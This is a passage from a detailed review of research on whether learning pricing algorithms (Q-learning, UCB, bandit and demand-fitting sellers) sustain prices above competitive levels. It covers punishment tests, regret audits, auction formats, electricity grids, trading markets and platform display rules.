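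When both sellers had the same costs, each of the three methods had at least one equilibrium with high prices. A firm acting only in its own interest could therefore choose a program that helps keep prices high. Q-learning sellers charged lower prices when they had fewer rounds together or when their starting values assumed an uncooperative rival. UCB sellers kept prices higher overall, but a Q-learning seller with random starting values was a best reply to most UCB sellers.

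In the earlier experiments by Calvano and colleagues, sellers kept a gain of 71% even when one seller's cost was a quarter of the other's. But when Luo and colleagues let each player choose its own strategy, unequal costs greatly reduced the high prices. This suggests that the earlier result depended partly on giving both sellers the same learning settings.

### Which results depend on the set-up?

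| Study | Algorithm | Market | Training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waltman and Kaymak | Q-learning, mostly without memory | Quantities, 2–6 firms | 1 million rounds | Profit gain of 74–84% at a learning rate of 0.5, about a third at 0.05 |
| Calvano and colleagues | Q-learning with one round of memory | Logit prices, 2–4 sellers | 400,000 to several million rounds | 70–90% with two sellers, 56% with four |
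| den Boer and colleagues | Q-learning with one round of memory | Logit demand, two prices only | Tens of thousands of rounds | 46% of runs reach a high-price equilibrium |
| Carissimo and colleagues | Q-learning, settings chosen by rival designers | Identical products, seven prices | 40,000 rounds | Slightly above competitive prices |
| Deng and colleagues | Q-learning, PPO and DQN | Three price-competition markets | Differs by method | Q-learning highest, PPO and DQN nearer the Nash price |
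| Frick | Soft actor-critic | Logit duopoly, any price in a range | 50,000 rounds | 10–60%, average about 30% |
| Luo and colleagues | Pretrained Q-learning, UCB and language models | Repeated pricing, two sellers | Pretraining, then limited play | High-price equilibria with equal costs, much weaker with unequal costs |

The best-supported finding covers a narrow case, in which two Q-table sellers with the same settings remember only the last round and explore less and less over a very long period. They end up charging well above the Nash price. This result holds across thousands of combinations of settings, when reimplemented in a second programming language, and after moderate changes to costs and demand.

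The effect of memory is less clear. Sellers without memory priced almost competitively in Calvano and colleagues' experiment, but firms in Waltman and Kaymak's did about as well without memory as with it. The experiments differ in several ways, including the kind of competition, the learning rate and the method of exploring, so comparing them does not show which difference is responsible.

How exploration ends seems to matter in every experiment that varied it. A fixed exploration rate returned Waltman and Kaymak's firms to the Nash output, and it led to far fewer high-price equilibria in the two-price market of den Boer and colleagues. A firm that kept experimenting in a live market, perhaps because its costs and customers kept changing, would be closer to these cases than to the standard one.

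## Are those high prices collusion?

Economists don't consider a high price collusion in itself. Calvano and colleagues use Joseph Harrington's definition, under which firms collude when a scheme of rewards and punishments gives each of them a reason to keep its price above the competitive level. A seller who undercuts the others must expect a response that makes undercutting unprofitable.

Prices alone cannot show whether such a scheme exists, because it consists mostly of what sellers would do in situations that rarely or never arise. Suppose two sellers have both charged 1.78 for a million rounds. The price record would be the same whether each would retaliate against a cut or neither had learned that cutting to 1.61 would earn more. Pai and colleagues therefore look at strategies, and note that a seller can collude in this sense only if its price depends on what happened before. Waltman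 and Kaymak's firms without memory do not meet that condition, although they held output down about as much as the firms with memory. Calvano and colleagues suspect that those firms had failed to learn the best output.

The distinction affects how long high prices would last. A company that discovers its program has overlooked a better price can replace the program. If the program avoids price cuts because they would be unprofitable, the company has no reason to replace it.

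### Forcing a price cut

Calvano and colleagues tested directly for punishment. They let two sellers' strategies settle, then forced one seller to undercut the other for one round, at the price that would earn it the most in that round. After that, both sellers followed the strategies they had learned.

If both sellers charge 1.78, each earns 0.323. A seller that cuts its price to about 1.61 earns 0.355, a gain of 0.032. In the runs that had settled at 1.78, the rival responded to a cut of any size by charging about 1.54, and the first seller then charged only slightly more than that. If both charge 1.54, each earns 0.250, so one round at that price costs the first seller 0.073, more than twice its gain from the cut, and prices take five to seven rounds to climb back. Overall, the cut lost money in more than 95% of cases and typically cost the seller 3–4% of its discounted profits.

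Calvano's group concluded that the programs had learned to collude. Across their 10,000 combinations of settings, profits were higher where the rival responded more harshly to a price cut, with a correlation of 0.76. After a small cut, both programs cut further in the next round, which would be odd if prices were drifting back to a resting point. The programs also never learned to punish a cut indefinitely. The group's explanation is that random experiments would soon have set off a permanent price war, so only strategies that eventually ended the punishment could keep prices high.

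### An audit of 1,024 pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of sellers in the same market for two million rounds each, then switched off learning and repeated the one-round undercut test. The rival responded by cutting its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their old pattern in 1,006. The undercut was unprofitable in 946 pairs, or 92%. On average, the seller that undercut gained 0.035 in profit at once and lost 0.208 afterwards.

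However, the seller in this test cuts its price once and then goes back to its old strategy, whereas a seller out for profit would also plan its next moves. The partner's frozen strategy depends only on the last pair of prices, so finding the best plan is a single-agent problem with 225 states, which a computer can solve exactly. The best plan raised a seller's profit by 17.5% on average, with a median of 16.2%. Only 124 of the 2,048 sellers were already playing a best reply, and only one pair had both sellers doing so.

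A gain of 17.5% is surprisingly large, because if both sellers charge 1.78, undercutting a rival that never reacted would add only 10%. The average must therefore include pairs with unequal or cycling prices, in which one seller was doing badly, or sellers that a clever rival could steer into charging more than usual. Steering is plausible because exploration fades, so the pair rarely visits some states. In those states, a seller's table contains its starting values or the results of a few trials, so its prices are close to arbitrary.

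Calvano's group had reported almost the opposite, with both sellers playing best replies in about half of all runs and an average shortfall of only 0.2%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think that calculation was narrower than theirs. They read it as testing whether a seller could gain by changing one price and then following its usual strategy, and only in the states the pair actually visits, so it would miss a plan with several unusual moves in a row. The original paper is ambiguous. It describes the calculation as finding each seller's best response, but also as solving a system of linear equations, which fits the narrower version.

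The audit then forced one seller to raise its price to 1.925, the monopoly price. In 960 pairs the rival responded by cutting its price to about 1.51, much as it did after an undercut, and prices then returned to their earlier level. Epivent and Lambin had already found this in the same market. A price rise helps the rival, so it is not obvious why a rule meant to deter undercutting would answer it with a price war. But some trigger strategies respond to any departure from the usual price, and Lopes de Moraes and De Losso accept that this result alone does not rule out a punishment scheme.

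Their explanation for the return is that in 914 of the 1,024 pairs, all 225 states eventually lead to the same final price or cycle, so prices return after any disturbance. Calvano's group had found the same in 92% of runs and read it as an ability to restart cooperation. The audit also ran the test on pairs of random tables, which returned to their old prices 70% of the time, taking 14 rounds on average compared with five for the trained pairs. Training makes the return faster and more reliable, but a return by itself is weak evidence of a strategy. The argument from small cuts is similarly weak, because a lookup table can jump from any price to any other and so can overshoot without punishing anybody.

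The trained sellers also did badly against an opponent that did punish undercutting. When they faced a trigger strategy that started at the high price, 77% undercut it within four rounds. A hand-written punishment rule fits in the same table and works as intended, so the table's format does not explain the failure.

### Strangers and finer price lists

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso switched off learning and paired sellers from different training runs, the collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, which corresponds to a fall in the average price from 1.78 to about 1.53. Calvano's group had seen a similar fall in profits, but their sellers were still learning and profits recovered, which can't happen with learning off.

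This does not prove that the original pairs had no punishment scheme. A seller that punishes any price other than 1.78 would also clash with one that insists on 1.70, although each could collude perfectly well with its own partner. But the index fell just as far, to 0.138, when the audit matched sellers that had settled on the same price. Two such sellers would presumably keep charging that price if they started there, but the test averages over all 225 starting states, and from most of the others they could not get back to it. The original partners had together learned a way to reach the high price, and it depended on both sellers' tables.

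The index also fell when sellers had more prices to choose from. Each pair still had two million rounds of training.

| Prices available | Collusion index | Cells in each seller's table |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.64 | 3,375 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 125,000 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 1 million |
| 200 | 0.23 | 8 million |

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso expected this, because a finer list spreads the same exploration over more states. But the largest tables are probably weak evidence about coordination. With 200 prices, a seller has four times as many cells as rounds, so it never tries most of them. In Calvano's set-up, a seller starts out favouring the best price against a rival that prices at random. That price is about 1.58, an index of 0.24. If the audit used the same starting values, its sellers on the finest lists were pricing as if they had learned nothing. Calvano's group let sellers train until their strategies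 were stable and still found a profit gain of 70% with 100 prices.

### Genuine or spurious?

*Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) calls high prices genuine collusion if retaliation sustains them, and spurious collusion if the sellers are merely missing a chance to earn more. In its test market, two sellers offer an identical product that costs 1 to supply, and buyers will pay up to 2.

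With random exploration, only patient sellers with memory reached high prices, which earned them more than 80% of the monopoly profit. Sellers without memory ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, or one step higher. Sellers with memory that cared little about the future also priced competitively. When sellers started with very high values in their tables instead of exploring at random, they charged high prices even without memory or patience, and they did not retaliate when the researchers forced a price cut.

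This is good evidence that the two kinds of high price have different causes. It is weaker evidence that retaliation sustains the first kind, because memory makes retaliation possible but also increases the number of situations a seller has to learn about from one to 225, which makes a better price easier to overlook. Short-sighted sellers with the same memory priced competitively, which counts against this alternative explanation, but they had an easier task because they only had to learn the current round's profit.

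Calvano and colleagues consider the response to price rises compatible with genuine collusion, because standard trigger strategies punish higher prices too. They still call it puzzling that programs learn this by trial and error.

*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) takes the same side. It describes the learned strategies as an implicit penal code, in which sellers normally follow one path of prices and each seller that departs from it triggers its own punishment path. It proposes detecting and dismantling the punishments. If the audit is right, though, the punishments aren't what keeps prices high.

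The audit has limits too. Its sellers trained for a fixed two million rounds, and the program reset the market every 10,000 rounds. When the researchers retrained five pairs under Calvano's stopping rule, the average gain from the best plan fell from 17.5% to 10.4%. All the results come from Q-tables in one market with one set of costs and one discount factor, and the argument about 225 states does not apply to neural networks.

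No real competitor could carry out the most profitable deviation, because it requires knowing the partner's price in every state, and a partner that kept learning would adapt while being exploited. So 17.5% is an upper limit on what a real competitor could gain. But a pair is in equilibrium only if neither side could gain by deviating, however hard the deviation is to find. Nearly all the pairs fail this test, even though their retaliation deters the simplest undercut.

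*Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) notes that sellers trained outside the market they operate in don't keep prices high, and that this applies to both genuine and spurious collusion.

### Estimates that go out of date

If retaliation isn't holding prices up, something else must be. The simplest candidate needs only two prices and no memory.

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
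|---|---|---|
| Charge high | 3 | 0 |
| Charge low | 4 | 1 |

Suppose two sellers run the same program and have so far always changed their prices at the same time. Each earned 3 when both charged high and 1 when both charged low, so each values high at 3 and low at 1 and keeps charging high. The value of 1 is what charging low earned in the past, but undercutting the rival now would earn 4. Charging low earns 1 more whatever the rival does, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to charge low.

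A seller updates its value for the low price only when it charges that price. With a learning rate of 0.1, one experiment with the low price while the rival charges high raises the value from 1 to 1.3, and it takes eleven such experiments to lift it above 3. If both sellers experiment in the same round, each earns 1, which pulls the value back down. If exploration ends before either seller's value for the low price exceeds 3, both charge the high price permanently.

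Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. In their analysis of such a game, sellers can also alternate between the high and low prices. When both charge the low price, they update its estimated value every round and it drops quickly, while the estimated value of the high price barely changes, so they soon return to the high price. Calvano and colleagues stress that this happens only when random exploration is limited.

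Programs that never act at random can synchronize even faster. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) describes earlier work on the UCB method in which two copies of the program competed in a market without random demand. Their internal records were identical after two rounds, and they moved together from the third.

John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes traced high prices to the rule that a seller updates only the value of the price it charged. Suppose each seller in the two-price game also calculates what the other price would have earned and updates both values. While both charge the high price, the value of the low price moves towards 4 every round, and after eleven rounds it overtakes the value of the high price, without either seller experimenting. Both then switch to the low price and stay there, because in every later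 round it earns exactly 1 more than the high price would have. In the pricing simulations by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, sellers without memory charged well above cost when they updated one value at a time. When short-sighted sellers updated all the values, prices fell to the competitive level.

This fix requires knowing how many buyers would have come at a price the seller didn't charge. Calvano and colleagues point out that such programs no longer learn entirely on their own, because someone has to supply a model of demand. In that study, the programs also assumed that rivals would behave competitively. High prices still emerged where the sellers had the memory and patience to sustain them.

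### Demand models that leave out the rival

Many firms do have a model of demand, but it may be wrong. A common method is to fit a demand curve to the firm's own past prices and sales, charge the price that maximises profit on that curve, and refit the curve as new sales come in. If the curve leaves out competitors' prices, this method can push prices up even without a Q-table, memory or punishment.

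Suppose each of two sellers sells 10 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price) units, and production costs nothing. The Nash price is 3.33 and the monopoly price is 5. Both sellers begin by experimenting independently with prices around 2. Each correctly finds that raising its price by 1 would cut its sales by 2 units, and that its best price is 3 while its rival charges around 2, so both move to 3.

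Each seller's sales now fall from 8 to 7. A seller that ignores its rival's price concludes that raising its own price by 1 loses it only 1 sale, because it does not account for the rival's increase. Once most of the data comes from joint moves like this, its fitted curve is sales = 10 − price, and the best price on that curve is 5. Both sellers then charge 5, the monopoly price, and earn 25 each. If one seller cut its price to 3.75 while the other stayed at 5, it would earn 28.1, but its model predicts 23.4, so it keeps its price at 5.

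Baek and colleagues prove a general version for markets with linear demand. Earlier models of such sellers needed some outside link between them, such as experiments that happened to coincide. Here the sellers experiment independently, and the correlation arises afterwards, because firms that start on the same side of the Nash price move in the same direction. When all firms experiment around the same average price, and the experiments are small and the later phase is long, the final price depends on that average:

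- If it is below the Nash price or above the monopoly price, all firms end at the monopoly price.
- If it is between the two, they stay there.

With two firms, at least a quarter of all possible starting points are certain to lead to high prices. Simulations using demand estimates from the Greater Boston rental market also quickly produced prices above the Nash level across a broad range of settings.

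The sellers in this model stop experimenting. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, study a similar market with random demand, in which sellers ignore their rivals. If the sellers keep experimenting, prices converge to the competitive level. If they experiment less, prices can end almost anywhere between the competitive and the collusive level, and the outcome differs from run to run.

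Wu and Zeevi also ask which model a seller would choose. When only one of two sellers takes its rival's prices into account, it earns the Nash revenue and the other earns less. When both ignore each other and keep experimenting, both earn less than the Nash revenue, because constant experimenting reduces revenue. A seller therefore does better by including its rival's prices, whatever the rival does. This makes high prices from a bad demand model look fragile, but only if firms can observe their rivals' prices and realise that the model is bad. Two firms that have stopped experimenting and are both earning the monopoly profit would have little reason to look for an error.

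### High prices without threats

High prices can also arise when one seller learns perfectly well and the other exploits that learning. Suppose two sellers set whole-number prices for an item that costs nothing to supply, and a buyer who will pay up to 10 buys from the cheaper one. Seller 1 charges 4 in a random 60% of rounds and 10 in the rest, whatever the other seller does.

Seller 2 learns to charge 9, because no other price earns it more. At 9 it wins only when seller 1 charges 10, and earns 3.6 per round on average. At 3 it would win every sale but earn only 3 per round. Seller 1 then earns 2.4 per round on average, from the rounds in which it charges 4, and the buyer pays 6 on average. If the two had competed down to a price of 1, each would have earned 0.5 per round.

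Seller 1 could earn 8 in any given round by charging 8. It doesn't, because seller 2 would learn to undercut a regular price of 8. Seller 2 charges the best price it can find, without punishing anyone or following any agreement.

In *Algorithmic Collusion without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran and others prove that arrangements like this can be a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, accepts the result but argues that it isn't collusion, because collusion takes at least two participants who could have chosen otherwise, and seller 2 is doing what any good pricing program should do when demand looks stable. Hartline still calls seller 1's behaviour non-competitive and wants regulators to act against it. Regulators may find it hard to distinguish such a seller from one that sets prices carelessly.

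### Ways to test a pricing program

These mechanisms can all produce the same prices, so a test for collusion has to use evidence other than prices. The proposed tests differ in the data they need and in what their results establish.

| Test | What the tester needs | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Force a one-round price cut | Both programs and demand | Whether the simplest undercut pays |
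| Force a price rise | Both programs | Whether the response is specific to undercutting |
| Pair programs with strangers | Programs from several training runs | Whether high prices depend on a particular partner |
| Calculate the best full plan | Both programs and demand | Whether the prices are an equilibrium |
| Map the strategy graph | Both programs' prices in every state | Whether the pair moves like known collusive equilibria |
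| Measure regret | One seller's prices, sales and likely cost | Whether the seller kept passing up better prices |

Checking whether a program takes competitors' prices as an input would be easier than any of these. But *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* argues that this may not be enough, because a program that sees only its own last price can still learn to punish itself for a price cut by keeping its price low afterward, which makes cutting unprofitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso cite an experiment in which programs restricted in this way kept prices high even with unfamiliar competitors.

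A strategy graph shows which prices come next from every possible state. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) starts with the two-seller logit market limited to three prices, which are the Nash price, the monopoly price and the midpoint between them. The sellers remember one round of prices, so there are nine states. In a competitive equilibrium, all nine can lead straight to the state in which both sellers charge the Nash price. In a typical collusive one, seven states lead to that low-price state, which then leads to the high price. A collusive graph therefore has a bottleneck, longer routes and few direct entries to its final state.

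After finding these features in the complete set of 101 equilibria, Eschenbaum and Meylahn looked for them in 1,800 trained pairs with 15 prices. Each feature's correlation with the profit gain was between 0.57 and 0.67 in size. The method needs no information on demand, costs or even which prices are high. But a correlation of 0.67 accounts for less than half of the variation in profits, and a correlation with profits does not show that retaliation makes undercutting unprofitable. The method also misses sellers that would punish forever. Of the 28 equilibria it classes as competitive, 27 contain a high price backed by permanent punishment.

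A regret audit does not require knowing a seller's motive. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) proposes to treat a seller as non-collusive if its calibrated regret, also called swap regret, shrinks to zero over time. In the two-price game, a seller that always charges high against a high rival has a regret of 1 per round, because charging low would have earned 4 instead of 3. It fails the audit whether threats, old estimates or a bad demand model kept its price up.

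The audit uses one seller's records and relies on random variation in that seller's prices to estimate what other prices would have earned. The original version required every price to have some chance of being charged in every round. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) relaxes this requirement. For prices the seller avoided, its method assumes the highest regret that the data allow, so a shop that always charges 2.99 and never 3.00 can still pass if that regret is low. A seller that prices badly will fail even if it hasn't colluded. Hartline and colleagues accept this because a profit-seeking firm has no good reason to use a program that doesn't optimise.

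They worry more about sellers that pass the test when they shouldn't. Ordinary regret, which compares a seller only with the best single price, is too weak a standard. They construct a market in which no seller has private information about buyers and one seller manipulates a learning rival. Both charge high prices in a constant share of rounds, yet the ordinary regret of both vanishes. By contrast, two sellers cannot both have vanishing calibrated regret while their prices stay above the competitive level. Hartline adds that a rival can exploit a program that guarantees only low ordinary regret more than one that guarantees low swap regret.

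The calibrated version also flags seller 1 in the example without threats, because seller 1 would gain 5.6 per round by charging 8 every time while seller 2 charges 9. Seller 2 has no regret, so it passes.

The harder problem is that the auditor usually knows a seller's cost only within a range. The audit passes a seller if any cost in that range would make its prices look competitive. Suppose two sellers in the logit market both charge 1.78 when their unit cost is 1. That would be the competitive price if their cost were 1.35, and even the monopoly price of 1.925 would be competitive if their cost were 1.53. Hartline and colleagues found the same weakness in simulations with Q-learning sellers, which failed the audit when the auditor knew their cost precisely and passed when the range was wide. They suggest investigating what costs are reasonable in the market concerned, and perhaps making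 suppliers of pricing software log the costs their customers enter.

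## How much does the outcome depend on the trading rules?

A regret audit covers one seller's program at a time, but a market's operator can change the rules that all the programs face. Researchers test such changes in simulation by altering the market while keeping the learning agents the same.

### Two auctions with the same equilibrium

*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) compares first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, with second-price auctions, where the winner pays the loser's bid. Two bidders compete a million times for an item that is worth 1 to each of them. They can bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, the higher bid wins, and ties are broken at random. In a single auction of either kind, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to bid 0.95, so theory predicts the same revenue from both.

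The bidders were Q-learning agents without memory that each stored a Q-value for 19 possible bids. Over 1,000 runs, the auctioneer's average revenue was 0.95 in the second-price auction and 0.24 in the first-price auction.

The theory of repeated games doesn't explain the gap between the simulated bids in the two auctions. The discount factor needed for trigger strategies to hold both bids at 0.05 is nearly the same, above 0.49 in the first-price auction and above 0.51 in the second-price auction. If the bidders took turns winning, low bids would be easier to sustain in the second-price auction, but the simulated bids there were high. Bidders without memory couldn't follow either strategy.

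Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the low bids to the way the bidders search after one of them breaks a tie. If both bid 0.30 in the first-price auction, each wins half the time and earns an average of 0.35 per auction. At the paper's discount factor of 0.99, those earnings have a total discounted value of 35.

1. Bidder 1 tries 0.35, wins every auction and earns 0.65 each time, so it keeps bidding 0.35.
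2. Bidder 2 now earns nothing at 0.30. Its value for that bid falls until other bids look better, and it starts trying them.
3. The search stops for a while when bidder 2 also arrives at 0.35. Each bidder again wins half the time but now earns 0.325 per auction, which is worth 32.5 in total.
4. Bidder 1 still values 0.30 at about 35, because it updates only the bid it makes. As its value for 0.35 falls towards 32.5, it goes back to 0.30. With some luck, bidder 2 comes down at about the same time.

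In a second-price auction, bidder 1 would pay 0.30 in the first step whether it bid 0.35 or 0.90. It has no incentive to lower its bid towards its rival's, so their next tie tends to be at a higher bid. In the first-price auction, the winner earns most by bidding just one increment more than the loser.

To check this explanation, Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several others. One was that the second-price auction is easier because bidding 0.95 there is never worse than bidding less. But the outcome was still competitive when the winner paid a weighted average of the two bids, mostly the loser's, even though no bid was best in every case under that rule. Letting bidders try only neighbouring bids changed little. In the second-price auction, bidders who both started at 0.40 climbed back to 0.95 if they explored enough. When the researchers added an artificial pull towards low bids, second-price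 bidders also ended up below the equilibrium.

Low bids in the first-price auction persisted under other changes to the market. A third bidder made them less likely at a discount factor of 0.99, but they returned at 0.999. A reserve price (a minimum acceptable bid) of 0.20 mostly eliminated outcomes below it, but it may also make the lowest remaining bid easier to settle on. Bidders learn early to avoid low bids because these rarely win against a rival that is still bidding at random. When the researchers allowed bids that could never win, a bid of 0.05 beat a random rival almost 30% of the time, and the bidders settled on 0.05 more often.

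### Telling bidders what would have won

In these auctions, a bidder found out only whether it had won. When Google moved its Ad Manager auctions from second-price to first-price in 2019, it also began telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Banchio and Skrzypacz gave their first-price bidders this information and had them use it to update their estimates of the value of each of the 19 possible bids after every auction. In 500 runs, bids rose almost to the competitive level.

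With this information, the bidders no longer return to low bids in step 4. When both are bidding 0.35, bidder 1 can now calculate that 0.30 would have lost. It lowers its value for 0.30, so it has no reason to go back to that bid. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes lowered prices in the same way, by having sellers update the values of prices they hadn't charged.

The result holds only if bidders use the information in this way. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that bidders might switch to programs that remember both recent bids, which would let them take turns winning or punish a rival. Publishing the winning bid could then lower revenue. The simulation also does not show how the information affected bids in Google's own auctions.

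### The smallest price step

Even the informed bidders often stopped at 0.90 instead of 0.95. When both bid 0.90, each wins half the time and earns 0.05 per auction on average. A bidder that raised its bid to 0.95 would win every auction but earn only 0.05 each time, so it would gain nothing.

The same arithmetic applies to any two sellers who split the customers when they tie. If their profit margin is m, each earns m/2 per customer in the market. Undercutting by one price step t takes every customer and earns m − t, which is more only if m is greater than 2t. Margins of up to two steps can therefore last without memory, threats or mistakes. That means a margin of up to 0.02 with a step of 0.01, or up to 0.10 with a step of 0.05.

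Exchanges set such a step, called the tick size, and Cartea, Chang and Penalva have studied its effect on collusion between trading algorithms. *Equilibria and Learning in Competitive Market Making* (2026) analyses market makers, dealers who quote both a buying price and a selling price, when all quotes must fall on a grid. It proves that undercutting a rival's selling price by one tick is profitable when that price is enough ticks above a threshold.

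A smaller price step reliably shrinks the built-in margin that ties can support. It also gives learning programs more prices to explore, so its effect through learning depends on how long they train. With a smaller step, the collusion index fell sharply in the audit by Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, where training time was fixed. Profits stayed high with a smaller step when Calvano and colleagues let sellers train until their strategies were stable.

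### Contracts for the lowest bidder

Public bodies often award a contract to the lowest bidder. *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2025) reduces this rule to two possible bids, a fair price and one that is 30% higher. With two equal firms and a contract worth 1, each earns 0.25 if both bid the fair price and 0.325 if both bid high. If only one bids high, it earns nothing and the other earns 0.50. Each firm therefore earns more by bidding the fair price, whatever its rival does.

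The researchers trained five kinds of program for 100 auctions and repeated this 100 times. The table shows the results for two equal firms, along with the outcome of choosing at random.

| Program | Both bid the fair price | Both bid high | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Deep Q-network variant | 37% | 16% | 47% |
| PPO with centralised training | 52% | 10% | 38% |
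| Q-values with fading random exploration | 70% | 3% | 27% |
| Thompson sampling | 72% | 4% | 24% |
| UCB | 40% | 58% | 2% |

(Thompson sampling picks each action with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far.)

Sadoune and colleagues conclude that the lowest-price rule generally resists tacit coordination. That may be right, but their agents trained for only 100 auctions, whereas the Q-learning sellers of Calvano and colleagues needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to reach high prices. The deep Q-network's results are close to those of random choice, so they probably reflect slow learning more than the rule.

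The UCB result has a simpler cause, which is that this version of UCB involves no randomness. Two identical copies therefore always make the same choice, like the UCB sellers that Baek and colleagues describe. The copies compare 0.325 with 0.25 and prefer the high price. When there are five firms of unequal strength, their records differ, and all five bid high only 8% of the time.

### Limits on the electricity grid

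Agents can also earn high profits because their rivals can't physically reach the customers. Suppose a town needs 60 units of power and the line into it carries 40. The only generator in the town must supply the other 20, and it can charge anything up to the price cap for them, whatever the generators outside bid. If the line carried 60, the town's generator could no longer do this.

In *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026) tried to separate this kind of market power from tacit collusion. Their simulated network has seven buses (connection points) and four generators with a combined capacity of 157 megawatts. Total demand is 66, 85 or 96 megawatts, and the generators' costs are equal, moderately different or very different. They simulated each of these nine combinations with and without limits on the power lines, for a total of 18 markets.

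Each generator learns one number, the slope of a bid curve that starts at its true cost. It observes its own sales and profit and the price at every bus, but not its rivals' bids. The agents learn with TD3, a refinement of the two-network method DDPG, and their value networks use joint market information during training. Each market ran for 100,000 rounds.

Without line limits, prices were only modestly above the competitive benchmark of marginal-cost bidding. That makes sense, because any three of the generators can meet even the highest demand, so none is indispensable. With line limits, prices were much higher, especially when demand was high and costs were similar.

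The researchers tested a market for collusion only if its learned behaviour was stable enough to disturb, was not simply every generator bidding at the bid limit, and left at least one generator with a more profitable bid that it wasn't using. Three markets qualified, all with line limits. They did not test the other fifteen further, so the results don't show how often collusion arises.

The three tests were:

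- **Punishment.** One generator switches to whatever bid is most profitable against the others' latest bids. If the others are colluding, they should cut their bids, reduce its profit and later return to their old behaviour.
- **Short-sightedness.** The agents train again with very little memory and a very low discount factor. If high prices depend on memory and patience, they should fall.
- **Repeated best responses.** Starting from the learned bids, the generators take turns switching to their most profitable bid. If they had been colluding, the early switches should pay at first, and profits should then drop below the learned level.

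| Market | Punishment | Short-sighted agents | Repeated best responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, very different costs | All three rivals cut their bids, then returned | No consistent fall in bids, but punishment vanished | Early gains, then mostly lower profits |
| Low demand, moderately different costs | Two of three rivals cut their bids | No consistent fall in bids, but punishment vanished | Early gains, then lower profits for all |
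| Medium demand, very different costs | No clear response | Bids almost unchanged, no punishment | No such pattern |

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou consider the two low-demand markets consistent with tacit collusion. They attribute the high prices in the medium-demand market to the grid, because the generators there did nothing to deter a deviation.

The case for collusion in the low-demand markets is weaker than the table suggests. The short-sightedness test was supposed to lower prices, but it didn't. The researchers still count it as support because the agents stopped punishing deviations. But if the agents kept bidding high after the punishments stopped, the punishments can't have been the main reason for the high bids, and the researchers accept that the grid also supports these prices. The best-response test has a similar weakness, because it shows that the generators would earn less if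 they competed harder, which could be true even if nobody was enforcing the high prices.

### Trading on private information

Traders who know more than the market are instead tempted to trade too much. *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) simulates two Q-learning traders who know what an asset will be worth at the end of each period. Noise traders place random orders. A market maker sees only the total of the informed and random orders and sets the price, so a large order from an informed trader moves the price against that trader. Information-insensitive investors buy when the price is below the asset's average value and sell when it is above, whatever the news.

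If the price moves by a fixed amount per unit, the model is Cournot's duopoly with orders in place of output, and colluding means holding orders back.

The simulated traders did hold back, for one of two reasons.

In a market with little noise and many information-insensitive investors, the two traders learned to punish large orders. They could tell from the last price whether somebody had traded heavily. If it was close to normal, both placed small orders. If it was far from normal, both placed large orders for a period or two and lost money. When they could no longer observe the last price, the extra profits disappeared.

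Dou and colleagues explain how trial and error leads both traders to place small orders. While everyone trades at random, large orders earn more, so both traders start by placing them. The price is then far from normal every period and profits are low. Whenever the price happens to be normal, a large order leads back to this low-profit state, so its estimated value keeps dropping. The estimated value of a small order barely changes because the traders seldom try one. Eventually the small order has the higher estimated value, both traders switch to it, and the higher profits reinforce the choice.

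In a noisy market, the traders trade cautiously because of a learning error. Suppose a small order always earns 1 and a large order earns 8 or −4 with equal probability, for an average of 2. With a learning rate of 0.15, a trader that correctly values the large order at 2 lowers its estimate to 1.1 after one loss and to 0.34 after two in a row. It then switches to the small order, and if it has stopped exploring, it never corrects the estimate. A run of good luck has no lasting effect, because the trader keeps using the large order and its estimate comes back down. Dou and colleagues call this error over-pruning. A trader that makes this error alone earns less, but when both traders make it, both earn more.

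As noise increases, profits first fall and then rise. They fall in a quiet market because more noise makes the last price less informative and weakens the punishments. They rise in a noisy market because more noise causes more pruning. Patience affects profits only in the quiet market, while a higher learning rate increases them in the noisy one. With few information-insensitive investors, over-pruning caused the profits at every noise level.

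A regulator who saw only the profits could choose the wrong remedy. Making recent prices harder to read would disrupt traders in the quiet market, but traders in the noisy market don't use recent prices. The simulations also needed between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, which would take between about eight months and 1,600 years at one trade per second.

### Which sellers do buyers see?

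An online marketplace can change competition by deciding which sellers to display. According to Dou and colleagues, simulations by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023) suggest that a platform can design its marketplace to benefit both consumers and itself. This may require rules that depend on sellers' past behaviour and do not treat all sellers alike.

The two-seller market with logit demand helps show why a simple, neutral rule may not be enough. If the platform shows buyers only the cheaper seller and chooses at random when prices are equal, the best common price for the two sellers is about 1.80. At that price the displayed seller earns 0.552, so each seller averages 0.276. A seller who charged slightly less would always be displayed and would about double its profit. Without the display rule, the best undercut from the monopoly price raises profit by only 22%.

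However, the rule also makes retaliation harsher. Sellers who undercut each other for the display push the price down to cost, where they earn nothing. Patient sellers could therefore still keep prices high with a trigger strategy, which works whenever the discount factor is at least 0.5, compared with 0.39 without the rule.

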